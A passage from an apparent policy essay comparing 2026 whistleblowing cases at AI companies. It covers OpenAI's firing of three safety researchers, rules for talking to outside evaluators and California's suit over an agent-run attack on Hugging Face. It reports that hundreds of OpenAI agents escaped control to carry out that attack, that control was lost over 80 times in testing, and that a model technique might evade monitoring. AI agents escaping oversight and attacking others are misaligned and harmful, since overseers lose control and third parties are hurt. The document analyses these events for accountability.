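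The employees failed to get action, and newspapers reported their emails only after the attack. By then the emails could help assign blame, but it was too late for them to prevent anything. Someone counting leaks in June 2026 would have found none from this dispute and might have concluded that the channel was working.

The critic Gary Marcus (2026) thought the emails would be damaging in court. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, he predicted that the headline would be "Exhibit One" if anyone sued OpenAI over its agents. This legal risk gives executives a reason to answer such emails properly, but it could also tempt them to discourage staff from putting warnings in writing.

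### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The best-documented dispute over what separates a permitted disclosure from a leak began on 1 October 2026, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The report came two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, which promised outside checks.

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They also studied monitorability, which is how well people can spot bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

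A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and advisers. The table combines the letter with their individual posts on X.

| Researcher | Relevant work | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had invited to examine the attack | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
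| Balesni | Seeking commitments from several AI companies to keep their models monitorable | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and senior executives knew of the work, he kept his managers informed, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang | Safety cases, and recruiting for an executive | She opened the executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by accident |

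Korbak says that OpenAI told him why it was firing him but did not put the reason in writing, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that a spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three for their safety work and denied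 any retaliation. OpenAI did not directly answer when reporters asked which policies the researchers had broken.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it did not fire the three researchers for their opinions. In September, all three had posted in favor of slower AI development or about other safety concerns. But by their own account, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition calling for a slower pace. Since so many colleagues shared that view, it alone does not explain the three dismissals well.

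EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) summarises a second *Wall Street Journal* article, published on 22 October. OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved for this but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert.

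That suspicion would be serious if true, because very few outsiders need information about model designs. Disappearing messages don't prove it, since many people who work on security use them by habit. But they remove the record that might have shown whether the researchers had stayed within the rules, which hurts an honest employee as much as the employer.

The researchers also denied leaking to the news site The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that might make it harder to monitor. They argued they had no motive, since the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree to limits on such designs. The article probably revealed more about how a frontier model works than any of the named whistleblowers did. Because the source is unknown, nobody outside the company can tell whether that person had raised the problem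 internally first.

### Unclear rules for talking to evaluators

OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say the company was developing them "in real time" during an unprecedented investigation. Both could be right if they mean different rules. OpenAI could have clearly banned discussing company secrets over an unapproved app without having decided how much of an incident log an employee may describe to METR. Its ban on unauthorised disclosures to third parties does not specify what an employee working with an evaluator may share.

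Wang says her dismissal was about a failure to remove access to an email account. Even a perfect rule on evaluators would not have helped her, so her case doesn't belong in this argument, and it would be a mistake to treat all three dismissals as punishment for cooperating with outsiders.

Aschenbrenner's 2024 dispute looks very similar to Balesni's. Both men say they shared work with outside researchers after removing the sensitive parts, that this was normal at the time, and that OpenAI later treated their contact with outsiders as a reason to dismiss them. Both accounts come from the people dismissed, but if staff were still unsure of the rule on such contact more than two years after the first dispute, OpenAI had not explained it well enough.

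In their letter, Korbak and colleagues ask the company to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A useful rule would have to settle ordinary cases. Suppose METR is investigating an incident and asks an engineer whether a log shows the agents coordinating. The rule could let the engineer answer immediately if the log falls within the agreed investigation, forbid any discussion of the design of unreleased models, and name someone to decide doubtful cases the same day. It should also provide for an approved messaging system that keeps a record. The company could use that record to catch real leaks, and employees accused of leaking could use it to defend themselves.

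The researchers believe their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, and no published survey of OpenAI's staff tests the claim, but the fear is reasonable. An employee who might have told an evaluator about a problem in confidence now has to consider losing their job for it. That risk makes silence more attractive, but it also makes an anonymous call to a reporter more attractive to someone determined to act. The dismissals could therefore reduce confidential discussion without reducing leaks.

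METR was among the assessors OpenAI took on in November, so OpenAI did not use the researchers' dismissal to end its work with METR, as they had feared. But Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented its agreements with the assessors as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's broader pledge. The approval rule for Apollo's assessors makes clear who may talk, mainly by allowing fewer people to do so.

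### California's complaint about thin answers

A confidential report to a regulator is most useful if the regulator can then get the evidence. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company had obstructed the state's investigation.

The state alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. It accuses the company of misleading the public about how safely it tests models. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, with:

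- a small amount of information that was already public
- the company's own blog posts
- redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, describing some incidents in general terms

According to the state, OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. But the complaint also says the company had recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The attorney general's office had therefore learned something important from OpenAI, even if the documents were as thin as it alleges.

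These are one side's claims at the start of a lawsuit. OpenAI has publicly responded to the wider charge of secrecy by conceding that it was slow and insisting that it takes safety seriously. Koch, Turner and Scorah quote Altman as saying of earlier delays in disclosing incidents, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked". Pusateri responded similarly in a September statement. OpenAI replied to a congressman in August by referring him to a technical presentation it had given at a security conference.

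That congressman, Greg Casar, called the reply insufficient, partly because OpenAI had not released the logs he requested. Casar (2026) had a good reason to want them. But logs of an AI-run cyberattack may contain methods that other attackers could copy, so OpenAI had a fair argument against making them public. That argument is much weaker against giving them to the attorney general, who could examine them in confidence. The company might still object that a subpoena is too broad or that the state can't keep the logs secure, but a judge can settle such disputes.

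An employee could greatly help investigators by telling the attorney general which log recorded the escape and which manager had received it. Investigators could then ask for that log by name, and a blog post would no longer be an adequate answer. The employee wouldn't have to hand over the log. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If any of those policies were part of the safety framework that SB 53 requires, employees could have reported the breach, with legal protection, before the attack.

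The complaint quotes a public warning by current and former OpenAI employees about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". So even a general warning can help a regulator, mainly by showing that people inside the industry take the danger seriously, but it can't replace evidence about a particular test.

### Warnings that contained opinions and no documents

Two more cases from autumn 2026 became public without any technical detail. Jacob Coxon's posts after he left Anthropic in September were about a race that no single company could have stopped, so his case is little evidence of how well Anthropic's internal channels worked. But he reached a huge audience without leaking a document, which weakens the idea that workers must publish secrets to be heard, though they may still need to publish them to be believed.

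By the time of Axios's 24 November report, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the strongest unreleased models were safe to release. They had evidently been arguing about it with colleagues, but it isn't clear how many of the article's sources had made a formal report. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back.

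Those answers address the substance better than the reply to the two OpenAI employees did, but they came after a reporter had the story. The story appeared less than two months after OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. The dismissals did not stop staff at the two companies from talking to the press, though they may have affected conversations with evaluators.

### Exposures that a reporting channel would not stop

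Some secrets got out, or could have, for reasons unrelated to an unanswered complaint. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours, through another company's software, and had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion and said that it exposed some customers' contact and account details but not model weights, source code or conversations. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules for reporting flaws. Cathedral said that it had followed research standards. The trade publication eSecurity Planet reported both accounts.

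The same month, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a room where executives met. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. If the accusation is true and the aim was spying, a better complaints office would not have prevented it.

Independent researchers had also found flaws at OpenAI that exposed internal messages, source code and users' chat logs, according to 杨. An attacker could have found the same flaws. The researchers said the company had not taken their reports seriously at first.

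These intrusions and the 2023 hack let people reach more confidential material than the staff cases are known to have made public. A company that wants to protect its secrets has to fix its security whether or not it improves its reporting channels. The two jobs overlap when employees notice a security weakness, as Aschenbrenner and the two OpenAI employees believed they had.

### The cases compared

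| Case | Concern | First channel | Answer | How it became public | Hazardous or security detail published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI intrusion, 2023 | A hacker had taken technical details from staff messages | Executives told staff and the board | The company did not tell the public or the FBI | Unnamed sources told the *New York Times* in 2024 | None known |
| Aschenbrenner, 2023–24 | Weak protection against espionage | Colleagues and managers, then the board | A warning, then dismissal; OpenAI denies that his concerns led to it | Press reports and his own interview | None known |
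| Jones, 2023–24 | Weak safeguards on an image generator | Microsoft, then OpenAI | Microsoft sent him to OpenAI, which did not reply | His open letters and CNBC | Some prompts, of low danger |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | Serious AI risks and agreements that silenced staff | Varied by signatory | OpenAI pointed to its hotline and a new committee | Open letter | None |
| SEC complaint, 2024 | Agreements that could deter reports to regulators | SEC | OpenAI said it protected such reports and had changed its exit terms | A senator's office gave it to reporters | None |
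| Two OpenAI employees, 2026 | Poor monitoring of models during tests | Email to executives | Tests had to continue quickly | *New York Times*, after the attack | None known |
| Coxon, 2026 | A dangerous race between companies | Not clear | Not clear | Posts on X | None |
| Three OpenAI researchers, 2026 | Monitorability and the Hugging Face investigation | Managers, board members and evaluators, as part of their work | Dismissal, for disputed reasons | Press reports, then their letter | None known; OpenAI alleges that they mishandled sensitive information |
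| Axios report, 2026 | Unreleased models that were hard to control | Internal debate | Both companies said they might slow down | Unnamed sources | None |

The fourth column doesn't show how often internal channels at AI companies work, because the press hears mostly about failures. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff at a company raise 200 concerns in a year, managers deal properly with 190, and 5 of the other 10 reach a newspaper. Readers will see only the five failures, although the channel worked 95 per cent of the time. A company that dealt properly with only 20 of the 200 could produce the same five stories if it frightened everyone else into silence.

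The cases therefore can't show how often internal channels fail or whether they make public disclosure rarer. They do show that two employees can warn the leaders of a major AI company about its testing and get a reply about the schedule, and that an engineer can raise concerns with two companies and see no change until a journalist publishes the prompts.

The last column is more encouraging, since nobody in these cases is known to have published model weights, weapon-making instructions or an unfixed security flaw. This is partly because a newspaper reporter who receives a dangerous document can describe it without printing it, so the column omits anything that left the company but didn't reach the public. The sample is also very small. Even if the nine cases were a random sample, which they aren't, finding no such disclosure would be compatible with a true rate of more than one in four.

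OpenAI appears in eight of the nine, counting Jones's report about its image generator and the Axios article. That may reflect worse management, a larger staff or more attention from journalists. A better comparison would need figures that only the companies have. Each company could publish these without helping anyone build a weapon or steal a model: how many safety concerns staff raised in a year, how many led to a change, how long the company took to respond, and how many of the staff who raised concerns had left a year later.
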